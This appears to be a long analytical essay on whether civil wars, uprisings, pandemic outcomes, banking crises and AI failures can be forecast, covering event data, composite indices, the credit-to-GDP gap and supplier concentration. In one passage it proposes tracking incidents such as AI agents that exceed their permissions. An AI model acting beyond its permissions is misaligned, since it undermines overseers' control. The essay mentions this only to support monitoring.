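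Blair and Sambanis (2020) tested this in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, using data from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which records events between pairs of actors in more than 300 categories, from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. Most earlier forecasters had merged these categories into a few broad groups, such as conflict and cooperation. Blair and Sambanis instead chose events that are important in theories of how conflict escalates to civil war.

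They reported that this model forecast the onset of civil war with high accuracy over shorter periods than had usually been possible. It did better than both models built from event data without a theory and models of countries' structural characteristics. They concluded that over short periods, process can substitute for structure.

In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) re-examined Blair and Sambanis's work and reported several important mistakes. They found that the main result depended entirely on the original method of calculating the AUROC. Once they corrected this and the other mistakes, several of the models without a theory did better than the escalation model.

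The dispute is about whether to smooth the ROC curve before measuring the area under it, which is the AUROC. To draw the curve, an analyst lowers the cut-off for a warning step by step and plots recall against the share of peaceful cases that get a false alarm. When there are few onsets, the curve is a rough staircase because each onset adds one large step. Beger and colleagues used this staircase, which is the usual practice. Blair and Sambanis had fitted a smooth curve to it, which requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

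An invented example shows how smoothing can change which of two models ranks higher. Both models' scores for peaceful cases follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A gives half of the onsets a score of 4, far above most peaceful cases, and the other half a score of 0, the same as an average peaceful case. Model B gives every onset a score of 0.8.

| | Model A | Model B |
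|---|---|---|
| AUROC from the actual ranking | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| AUROC after smoothing | 0.81 | 0.79 |

In this example, smoothing replaces A's two clusters of onsets with one bell curve that has the same average (2) and standard deviation (2). This treats many of the missed onsets as if they had moderately high scores, so A overtakes B.

Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that the criticisms were misguided or inconsequential. They argued that the choice of curve is subjective and that their critics' conclusions depend on it just as much. After adding more performance measures and more variations of the test, they reported that the escalation model did as well as or better than the alternatives. This is weaker than the original claim that it did better.

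The staircase seems the safer default because the area under it depends only on how the model ranked the cases, while the area under a smoothed curve also depends on an assumption that may be wrong. The differences may well be too small to matter. In a test with ten onsets, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08. Comparing models on the same cases removes some of that noise, but a lead of two or three hundredths would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

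It is therefore unsettled whether theories of escalation improve forecasts. The finding that recent events help to forecast civil war over short periods is better supported, because Beger and colleagues found that the ad hoc models, not the structural one, outperformed the escalation model. Their correction counts against a particular theory, but it gives little support for tracking structural indicators such as infant mortality instead of recent events such as clashes.

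### Continuing violence and new outbreaks

Recent events look most predictive when forecasters count crises already under way, as Hegre's 2013 conflict model did. Such forecasts can help an aid agency decide where to send food, but they give no warning to a country at peace.

Mueller and Rauh (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found that the chance of a new outbreak in the next quarter was over 30% just after a conflict ended, and fell steadily to below 1% after ten years of peace. They counted an onset only in the quarter when violence broke out and dropped the later quarters of the same conflict. They call prediction in long-peaceful countries the "hard problem", and argue that it matters most for prevention because a first outbreak can trap a country in cycles of violence.

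Dropping continuing conflicts is therefore not enough to make a test hard. Suppose 20 countries have had a recent conflict and each has a 15% chance of another outbreak this quarter, while 180 have been peaceful for years and each has a 0.5% chance. On average, the first group will have 3 outbreaks and the second will have 0.9. A forecaster who knows only which countries had a recent conflict, and warns about all 20, will catch 77% of outbreaks and have an AUROC of about 0.84. Among the long-peaceful countries, the same forecaster will catch none and have an AUROC of 0.5.

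Local data have the same problem. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues used several kinds of machine learning to predict violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia, the two countries with the richest local records. They had two decades of detailed data on violence and hundreds of annual risk factors. The models reliably found places where violence was high and persistent, but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. Blattman and colleagues concluded that even in this best case, the models fell short of a workable early-warning system.

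They also found that rich social and economic data could largely replace detailed histories of violence. Blair and Sambanis had found that event data could replace structural data. The two results are compatible if both kinds of data partly record where violence is likely.

The strongest case for relying on recent events comes from Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*. They argue that violence feeds on itself through retaliation and repression, and that armed groups need time to regroup between attacks, so last month contains more information about next month than a country's institutions do. In its simplest form, their model is

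y_t = ρ · y_(t−1) + ε_t

where y_t is the level of violence in month t, ρ is the share that carries over from the month before, and ε_t is a random shock.

The models forecast monthly deaths in about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024 and were retrained each year on past data. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.572 for a model that used only past violence. Adding GDP per person, regime type, population and ethnic diversity reduced it to 0.571, a difference that chance could easily explain. A third model, which left out the monthly history, had an error of 0.742, about 30% higher. It was meant to be the structural model, but its most important predictor was the previous year's total deaths, so a purely structural model would probably have done worse.

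Three features of the test favoured past violence. It included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, so every country had a long record of violence to learn from. Chadefaux and Schincariol say their result may not apply to onset in peaceful countries, where past violence gives no signal. The structural measures were coarse, and most change no more than once a year. The main forecasts looked only one month ahead. The results were similar at three and six months, but the value of recent events must fade eventually. If ρ is 0.9, about half of a sudden rise in violence remains after six months, 28% after a year and 8% after two years. The Task Force model, by contrast, was almost as accurate with data from four years before an onset as with data from two.

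Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about short-range forecasts in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*. They forecast deaths one to twelve months ahead and found that slow-moving structural data added little once their model included recent violence. The persistence of violence and its spread from neighbouring areas mattered most.

Structure may still be important despite these results. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, forecast communal violence, such as clashes between farmers and herders, in small areas of West Africa. Data on governance and data on the environment each improved the forecasts when they left out past violence, but neither made a real difference when they included it. They explain that past violence already reflects the effects of bad governance, so governance data adds less to a model that includes past violence.

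Even when governance causes violence, knowing how a district is governed may add little to a forecast based on its recent history. Suppose governance causes all of the difference in violence between districts. Half are badly governed and have violence in 80% of years, and the other half are well governed and have it in 10%. An analyst who knows only that a district was violent in each of the last two years can infer that it is almost certainly badly governed, with odds of 64 to 1, and should forecast a 79% chance of violence next year. Learning for certain that the district is badly governed raises the forecast only to 80%. For a new district with no history, the analyst would start at 45%, and learning about its governance would move the forecast to 80% or 10%.

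Recent news coverage may help forecast conflict where there has been no violence. Mueller and Rauh trained a model on 3.8 million newspaper articles, which the model sorted into topics by the words they used. In long-peaceful countries, some of the most useful signals were topics that became less common before an outbreak, such as justice, diplomacy, the economy and daily life. They reported that these hard cases could be forecast, and that including the topics improved the forecasts. However, progress has been slow. In September 2026, Micaela Wannefors of Uppsala University still called onset the hard problem in the title of a conference paper, *The Hard Problem of Conflict Forecasting*.

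### Sophisticated models against simple ones

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, has run two public forecasting contests. These allow a fairer comparison because every team forecasts the same thing. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change anywhere. Even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places.

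For the second contest, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the answers. They also made forecasts for 2018 to 2023 as a test. Each forecast had to give probabilities for a range of possible death counts, since a small chance of a massacre and a large chance of one death can have the same average.

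The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises probability placed far from what happened, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 90% chance of none, the score is 1 (100 × 0.1²) if nobody dies and 81 (100 × 0.9²) if 100 people die. A forecaster who always predicts no deaths scores 0 and 100 in the same two cases.

Simple benchmarks set the standard. For whole countries, their average scores over the six test years were:

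| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| No deaths | 56.8 |
| Close to the latest month's deaths | 158.2 |
| Any of the same country's past 12 months, equally likely | 49.4 |
| Random months from any country's past 20 years | 56.2 |

Both the best and the worst of these forecasts used a country's recent history. The forecast based on the latest month had an error score of 679 in 2023, compared with 54 for predicting no deaths. Most of that error seems to come from Ethiopia. The forecast extended the violence of October 2022 through all of 2023, but the two sides in Ethiopia's Tigray war signed a peace agreement in November 2022. Recent events are a better guide when a forecaster uses a year of them than when the forecast rests on one very violent month.

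According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the past-12-months benchmark was ahead of every team in February 2025, partway through the real forecasting period, for both countries and smaller areas. The benchmark uses no data on elections, poverty or protests, and it can never predict a death in a country that has had none for a year. At least one contestant's model had a similar limit. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the contest article, describes an entry based on each country's past deaths that could not, by construction, predict an outbreak.

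Some of the complex models beat the benchmarks on the test years. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) forecasts deaths in squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. Its main model scored better than every benchmark in all six years. The lead over the best benchmark was about 10% in 2018 but less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022, the two deadliest years. The paper's models later ranked first among the teams' forecasts for small areas in the real period, though that doesn't show that they beat the benchmark there.

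A model can be useful even if its lead is small. Suppose 100 people die in one month out of ten and none in the others. A forecaster who correctly gives each month a 10% chance will average 9 points, while one who always predicts no deaths will average 10. If the deaths come in one month out of 100, the first forecaster's lead shrinks to 1%. Only a forecaster who could tell which month would be violent could score close to zero. Mittermaier and colleagues found through simulations that the small gaps between scores probably reflected sizeable differences in quality. But they found that their models were better at predicting where people would die than when.

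Forecasts from such systems can look much like a map of the previous year's violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, mostly in and around the previous year's hot spots, but only seven squares had that many, so its precision was at most 37%. The example comes from researchers promoting a rival method, so it may not be typical. At the country level, VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, according to the UN information service ReliefWeb. This record is useful for planning aid, but the deadliest countries are often the same from year to year, so it is weak evidence that VIEWS can foresee a new war.

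### What this means for AI forecasts

Event-based forecasting has succeeded by using records of behaviour, so its successes don't show that AI capability scores can forecast breakdown. The closest measure in this research is military spending, which Predictive Heuristics groups with the slow structural variables. AI capability changes much faster than military spending, so it might be more helpful for predicting when breakdown will happen, but forecasters would have to show this with records of actual breakdowns.

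A closer equivalent of event data would be a dated record of what AI systems, their users and their attackers have done. It could include decisions that reviewers reversed, agents that exceeded their permissions, and attempted break-ins. Even a short record could be very informative for an agency whose software is already failing. If Michigan had checked 20 of MiDAS's fraud findings in the first month, and the error rate was already the 93% that reviewers later found, about 19 would have been wrong. By simply forecasting that the next month would be like the last, the agency could then have seen the problem more than a year and a half before it stopped using the program in this way. Such a forecast does little to prevent a war from continuing, but it can help prevent most of the harm from a gradual breakdown.

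The first failure will be harder to predict because an agency that has just bought an AI system, like the district with no history, has no past failures to forecast from. Facts about its auditors and its ability to work by hand may therefore add more to a forecast than regime type did in Chadefaux and Schincariol's test. These facts are worth measuring, though the record on first outbreaks of war gives no reason to expect precise dates for first failures.

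People can also change their behaviour once they know forecasters are using it. Chadefaux and Schincariol warn that armed groups may move to avoid detection, and that governments may suppress reports of violence if those reports bring intervention. They expect this to affect forecasts based on past violence less, because deaths are hard to hide completely. Wrongly refused benefits are much easier to hide, so if regulators used incident reports to decide which agencies to inspect, a fall in reports might mean fewer failures or just less reporting. Inspectors would have to check some decisions at random to find out which.

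## Did indices of fragility and preparedness give warning?

Where there are no past failures to learn from, forecasters can use a *composite index*, a single score that experts build from several indicators. Governments and aid organisations already use such indices to judge how fragile a state is or how ready it is for an epidemic. The Arab uprisings of 2011 and the COVID-19 pandemic tested two of the best-known indices, and the 2008 financial crisis tested the indicators that economists use to predict trouble in banks.

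### Building a score

Suppose an auditor wants to rank benefits agencies by how well they would withstand a failure of their AI systems. The auditor chooses two indicators: the share of automated decisions that staff check, and the share of claims that staff could process by hand. Across all agencies, the first runs from 0% to 10% and the second from 0% to 50%. To make them comparable, the auditor puts both on a scale from 0 to 100:

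scaled score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The auditor then multiplies each scaled score by a weight and adds the results.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 8%, scaled to 80 | 5%, scaled to 50 |
| Claims staff could process by hand | 20%, scaled to 40 | 30%, scaled to 60 |
| Index with equal weights | 60 | 55 |
| Index with weights of 25% and 75% | 50 | 57.5 |

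A leads with equal weights, but B leads whenever checking gets less than 40% of the weight. Scaling can also reverse the order. If another agency starts checking 40% of its decisions, the top of the checking scale rises, and the scaled scores for checking fall to 20 for A and 12.5 for B. B then leads by about 36 to 30 with equal weights, although neither A nor B has changed.

Adding the scores also lets a strength cancel out a weakness. With equal weights, an agency that scored 100 for checking and 0 for manual processing would get 50, the same as an agency that scored 50 on both, even though the first agency could not pay anyone during an outage.

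The Task Force estimated its model's weights from past crises, whereas experts usually choose the weights in a composite index by judgement. They can therefore build an index for a kind of disaster that has never happened, but they can't know its error rate until somebody compares its scores with outcomes.

### The Arab uprisings

The Fund for Peace, a US think tank, publishes the Fragile States Index every year. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on 12 indicators, where 10 is the worst, and adds the scores with equal weight. The indicators cover the security apparatus, factional elites, group grievances, economic decline, uneven development, emigration, state legitimacy, public services, human rights, population pressure, refugees and outside intervention. Software searches millions of documents for phrases linked to each indicator, and researchers combine the results with official statistics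 and their own reviews.

In the 2010 edition of the index, Egypt and Syria were in the most fragile third of 177 countries, but Libya and Tunisia were not among the hundred most fragile. The uprisings began in Tunisia that December, and Libya was at war within months. A foreign ministry using the ranking to decide where to prepare for unrest would have had to include most of the 177 countries to reach Tunisia.

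A similar index, published in 2009 by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, did no better. It rated the risk of unrest from 1 to 10, and Gordon gives some of its scores in *Forecasting Instability*. Of the countries that had major uprisings, Tunisia scored 4.6, the same as the United Kingdom, and Egypt scored 5.4, the same as Israel. Syria scored 5.8 and Yemen 6.1. Algeria (6.6), Lebanon (7) and Iraq (7.9) all scored higher but had no revolution. These seven countries are a small and selective sample. Buterbaugh, Calin and Marchant-Shapiro, in *Predicting revolt*, tested several measures of state fragility more systematically and found that none predicted the violence or the changes of regime.

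The publishers of these indices can reply that they never meant them as forecasts. The Fragile States Index describes a country's condition at one moment and doesn't measure how fast it is changing. As Gordon shows, many of the conditions that analysts later blamed for the uprisings had hardly changed for years. Average youth unemployment in Arab countries was about the same in 2009 as in 2000, and Egypt's corruption score barely changed between 2000 and 2010. Income per person in Tunisia had risen by 47% since the 1990s.

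Gordon suggests watching food prices and opinion surveys instead. World food prices, adjusted for inflation, rose 41% between 2005 and 2010, and the share of Egyptians satisfied with public transport fell from 78% to 48% in one year. These are plausible signals, but Gordon picked them after the event. Food prices rose for every country that imports food, including many that stayed calm, so a forecaster would need to know how often such signals are false alarms.

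An indicator can also improve for a bad reason. North Korea's fragility score improved when fewer people left the country, which may only have meant that its border guards had become more effective.

### The countries best prepared for a pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a US nonprofit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and public trust. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. New Zealand tied for 35th place with 54.0.

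By 15 May 2020 the United Kingdom had recorded 495 deaths per million people, the United States 260 and New Zealand 4. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 rich countries on their performance up to that date. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between these ranks and the countries' ranks on the Global Health Security Index was −0.41, so countries rated as better prepared on the index tended to do worse.

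That comparison was also flawed. Abbey and colleagues built their ranking as another composite index, giving equal weight to cases, deaths, tests and the share of patients who had recovered. The recovery rate they used was 124% for New Zealand and 0.45% for the United Kingdom, which can only reflect faulty or missing records. The preparedness index also did better than its top two countries suggest. Australia and South Korea, ranked fourth and ninth for preparedness, came second and third for performance.

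Indices that draw on the same ideas about preparedness can agree with each other and still share the same mistakes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the GHS Index with a separate set of scores from the World Health Organization (WHO) and found a correlation of 0.82, so the two largely agreed on which countries were prepared. But higher scores on either were weakly correlated with more deaths per million by July 2020 (0.31 and 0.37).

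### Correcting the death counts

Early comparisons relied on officially recorded deaths, which depend on how well a country tests for COVID-19 and registers deaths. Preparedness improves both, so a well-prepared country may appear to have done worse because it counts more of its deaths. Rich countries also tend to have high preparedness scores and older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

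An invented example shows how much these two problems can distort a comparison. Two countries each have a million people, with 20% over 65 in one and 5% in the other. In a reference country, the disease killed 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Officially recorded deaths | 1,700 | 300 |
| Excess deaths (actual deaths minus those expected in normal times) | 1,800 | 1,500 |
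| Deaths expected at the reference country's rates | 2,400 | 975 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.54 |

By the official count the older country did nearly six times as badly, but after both corrections it did twice as well.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 183 countries, with the United States as the reference. Before correcting for age, the correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was 0.11, which chance could explain. After the correction it was −0.39, so countries rated better prepared tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. This correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation in age-adjusted excess deaths between countries.

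Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed most of the link between high Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores and worse pandemic outcomes to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that began earlier. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the link also reversed over time in the main European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between GHS scores and death rates there was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

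This result only partly rehabilitates the index. Ledesma and colleagues found it using estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre that uses a statistical model to estimate unreported deaths. They could not reproduce it with estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. If the institute's model relies on national characteristics that correlate with preparedness, some of the correlation may come from the model itself. The main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, so it did not test a forecast made before the pandemic. The research team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website.

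*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* repeated the corrections one at a time, holding income constant. Each 10% increase in the GHS score was associated with 3% more recorded deaths after 300 days. Adjusting for under-reporting changed this to 7% fewer deaths, and adjusting for age as well changed it to 10% fewer. The 95% interval for the last figure ran from 19.5% fewer to no difference, so the evidence that preparedness saved lives is suggestive at best. The evidence is stronger for the title's claim that prepared countries kept more complete records.

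### Trust and wealth

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, reported the best-known negative result. It studied infection rates and death rates among those infected separately, in 177 countries up to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income and population density, and death rates for age, body weight and other health risks. It compared the adjusted rates with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten of social and political conditions.

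None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful association with either rate. Countries where people trusted one another and their government had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If these associations were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have reduced infections worldwide by 40% (95% interval 24% to 51%). Doing the same for trust in government might have reduced them by 13%.

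It is uncertain whether trust itself reduced infections. Some of the trust surveys dated from as late as 2021, so governments may have earned trust by handling the pandemic well. Trust between people is also correlated with equality and honest government, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced infections.

The method may also have underestimated the effect of preparedness. Bollyky and colleagues first removed the effect of income from infection rates, then compared what was left with each country's unadjusted preparedness score. Because rich countries tend to be better prepared, the first step would also have removed part of any effect of preparedness. If the correlation between income and preparedness were 0.7, the estimated effect would be about half its true size, because 1 − 0.7² is 0.51. A bias of that size could hide a modest effect but would not eliminate a large one.

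*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that the GHS index mostly measures how developed a country is. Among 59 countries with complete monthly death records, those with higher GHS scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the study separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies scored about ten points higher on average and had fewer excess deaths, which accounted for most of the overall pattern. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is useless. Still, the index gave little help in distinguishing among rich countries, including the two it ranked highest, which had attracted the most attention.

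Earlier evidence for the index may have had the same weakness. According to New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, researchers found that the share of all deaths caused by ordinary infectious diseases fell by 4.8% for each ten-point rise in the 2019 score. Wealth reduces deaths from such diseases in many ways, so this pattern could have appeared even if the index did not measure readiness for a new disease.

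### Sixty causes and one crisis

Economists had a similar disappointment after 2008. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, asked whether data from 2006 or earlier could explain why some countries suffered more than others. No single number records how badly a country suffered, so they treated severity as a hidden quantity behind four visible symptoms: changes in output, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. In simplified form, the model is

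symptom = β × severity + error

severity = γ × possible cause + error

The software estimates both equations together. Here β measures how strongly each symptom reflects the crisis, and γ measures how much each possible cause contributed to it.

Rose and Spiegel tested more than 60 possible causes in 107 countries, including the quality of bank regulation, house prices, government debt and the rule of law. They tested most of them one at a time, always controlling for population and income. The only robust predictor was stock market growth relative to the economy between 2003 and 2006, and countries with more of it suffered more. With 60 tests, about three causes should look significant by chance, but this estimate was five times its standard error, so it was probably not a fluke. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), Rose and Spiegel repeated the exercise with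 later data and still found few reliable indicators, although countries with trade and income surpluses seemed better protected.

This test should have been easy, because the researchers already knew that a crisis had happened and when. They concluded that a real early-warning system, which must also predict the date, would be even less likely to succeed. But their model treated each country separately. A bank in a healthy economy can still collapse because it bought bad American mortgages, and no list of domestic conditions would reveal that risk.

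### A better record for credit

One banking indicator, the *credit-to-GDP gap*, has done much better. It is a single structural indicator rather than a composite index, and it measures how far lending to households and companies, as a share of GDP, has risen above its long-run trend. If private debt is 150% of GDP and its trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe published early work on it in 2002 for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, so the idea predates the 2008 crisis.

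BIS economists calculate the trend with a method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If y is the ratio of credit to GDP in each quarter and τ is its trend, the filter chooses the τ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ[(τ_(t+1) − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_(t−1))]²

The first part penalises the trend for straying from the data, and the second for bending. The economists set λ at 400,000, which makes the trend very smooth. They recalculate the trend each quarter using only the data up to that date.

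In *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, Drehmann (2013) tested the gap on 39 economies and 33 crises, with data from as early as 1970. A warning counted as correct if a crisis began within three years. The false-alarm rates below follow from Drehmann's figures.

| Warn when the gap exceeds | Crises predicted | Calm periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 91% | 44% |
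| 4 points | 85% | 35% |
| 6 points | 82% | 27% |
| 8 points | 79% | 21% |
| 10 points | 70% | 15% |

If a crisis followed within three years in 10% of cases, about a third of the warnings at the ten-point threshold would be correct. That is far better than the Task Force model's 7%, partly because a three-year window gives each warning more time to come true.

The choice of data mattered a great deal. When Drehmann counted only lending by domestic banks, the ten-point threshold predicted just 48% of crises. Before 2008, much of the growth in British lending came from outside ordinary banks, so the narrower measure showed no large boom. A forecaster who tracks the right condition can therefore still miss a crisis by measuring only the traditional part of it.

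The gap probably did better than Rose and Spiegel's indicators because it compares each country with its own past. Rose and Spiegel tested the amount of credit relative to GDP, which can be permanently high in a country with a large, stable financial system. The gap rises only when borrowing grows unusually fast, which is closer to the cause of a crisis. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2013), the only measure that matched the gap was the share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt.

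Critics have mostly attacked the trend, which can stay high after a boom and hide the start of the next one. If the trend stands at 160% of GDP and credit falls to 130%, the gap is −30 points, and a new boom could add nearly 30 points before the gap turned positive. BIS economists accept that the filter can produce "spurious dynamics" but found problems with the proposed replacements too, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*. VoxEU's *The BIS credit-to-GDP gap and its critiques* notes that the result can depend on the year a country's data begin, especially if its financial system has changed since, but finds no compelling reason to abandon the measure. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used nearly 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the gap predicted crises best with a much lower λ,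 which makes the trend follow the data more closely.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many of the criticisms have merit, including doubts about how well the gap works in emerging economies. But they argue that some critics misunderstand its role, since regulators are meant to use it as a guide alongside their own judgement.

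### Plans, people and neighbours

The GHS Index's individual indicators show where a preparedness score can go wrong. Ledesma and colleagues correlated each indicator with age-adjusted excess deaths. A more negative correlation means that higher-scoring countries more strongly tended to have fewer deaths.

| Indicator | Correlation with excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
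| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 |
| Practising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

Measures of epidemic preparation had weak correlations, while measures of the general quality of government had the strongest. Wealth probably explains part of the difference, because rich countries tend to have effective governments. The difference would also arise if index-builders mostly recorded whether a plan or an emergency centre existed. They can find a plan on a ministry's website, but they can't easily find out whether officials will follow it. Rose and Spiegel's measures of bank regulation, which also failed to predict who would suffer, described the powers supervisors had rather than how they used them.

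The GHS Index gave little weight to politics and trust. The United States ranked first in four of the six categories and second in another, but 19th for the risk environment, the category most strongly related to deaths in Ledesma and colleagues' study. Giving that category more weight would have lowered the American score but would not have singled out New Zealand, which ranked 23rd. No index published in 2019 could have included the decisions either country's leaders made in March 2020. New Zealand is also an island country that could close its borders, an advantage the index hardly measured.

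None of these scores includes links between countries. Suppose a country has a 3% chance of a home-grown banking crisis, but its banks have also lent heavily to a neighbour with a 10% chance of a crisis, which would spread half the time. The country's total risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 8%, but an index of its own condition would show only the 3%. Germany was in this position in 2007, when its banks' losses came mainly from the United States and Ireland. Drehmann found that the gap's record improved slightly after excluding the German, Swedish and Swiss crises of 2007 and 2008, which had foreign causes. The Arab uprisings also spread across borders, after people elsewhere saw Tunisians remove their president.

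A reassuring score can add to the danger if people believe it. Gordon compares fragility scores to the AAA ratings that credit agencies gave to mortgage securities. Moody's rated $869 billion of these securities AAA in 2006 and downgraded 83% of them the next year. Investors had assumed that AAA meant the same for a bundle of mortgages as for US government debt. An official who saw Tunisia scored level with Britain could have made the same mistake.

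### Warnings that prevent the crisis

An indicator can also look less accurate because people acted on its warnings. Suppose it flags ten countries, each with a 40% chance of a banking crisis, and misses two others that will have one. If nobody reacts, four of the ten will have crises on average, so precision will be 40% and recall will be four out of six, or 67%. If regulators respond to every warning and halve the risk, only two of the ten will have crises on average. Precision falls to 20% and recall to 50%, although the indicator is just as good and has helped prevent two crises. An analyst who re-estimated the indicator's weight from these results would set it too low.

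This problem will probably affect the credit gap from now on. Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, made the gap a common guide to when banks should build up extra capital. They should start when the gap reaches two points and hold the maximum extra capital when it reaches ten. The 33 crises that Drehmann studied began before regulators could have made much use of the gap, so they are a fairer test of it than later crises will be.

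Around 2000 the gap gave a warning for Germany, and no crisis followed. The warning can't have prevented one, because nobody was yet using the gap to set policy. Drehmann defends the warning because German banks came under enough stress in the early 2000s that extra capital would have been worthwhile. A similar defence applies to Britain, where the gap signalled danger more than three years before each of the last two crises and the scoring counted these early warnings as errors. Both defences are reasonable, but a forecaster who accepts near misses and early warnings as successes must also count how often near misses occur without any warning.

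Forecasters need a record of who acted on each warning, when and how, to tell prevention from a false alarm. They could then compare flagged countries that acted quickly with similar ones that delayed. The same record would help them assess warnings about AI. If a regulator flags 50 agencies and 30 of them add human reviewers, later failures among the other 20 are better evidence of the warning's quality than failures among all 50, provided that the 30 were not already better run.

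### Choosing what to repair

An index that predicts badly may still help people decide what to fix. Bollyky and colleagues note that the WHO designed its preparedness evaluations to help countries write national action plans, not to rank them. For that purpose, the component scores matter more than the total. New Zealand, for example, scored 54 overall but ranked 27th for preventing outbreaks and 107th for detecting them.

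But a low score doesn't prove that fixing the weakness is worth the money. Suppose that $1 million spent on laboratories would prevent ten deaths in an epidemic, while $5 million spent on hospital staff would prevent 30. Staffing would prevent more deaths, but laboratories would prevent more per dollar. No health ministry can buy an effective government, the strongest correlate of survival. Officials need evidence that changing a condition changes the outcome, which a correlation between countries can't provide.

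An index is also more useful if it measures something close to the failure. For example, the auditor could hold a surprise exercise in which staff at the benefits agencies in its ranking must pay 100 claims without the software. If an agency's staff manage only 15, it has found a fault it can repair, even if nobody knows how likely an outage is. The result would be harder to fake than a written continuity plan, and the auditor could repeat the exercise a year later to see whether the repair had worked.

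## Does concentration in the AI market signal a coming breakdown?

Market concentration is better evidence of how far a failure would spread than of when one will happen. Forecasters can use it to estimate how many agencies would stop on the same day because they use the same supplier. A surprise exercise at one agency can show only whether that agency could pay people without its software.

### Counting suppliers

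Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Four suppliers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. One supplier with the whole market gives the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value, which is about 3.3 in the four-supplier example.

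The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for a single market can miss a supplier that all the vendors share. A market split equally among five AI vendors scores only 2,000. But if all five run their software on the same company's cloud computers, an outage there would stop all of them, and the index for the cloud services they use is 10,000, the maximum. An analyst therefore needs to calculate the index for every layer of the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists five layers for generative AI: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. It also notes that many banks depend on chip makers only indirectly, through their cloud suppliers.

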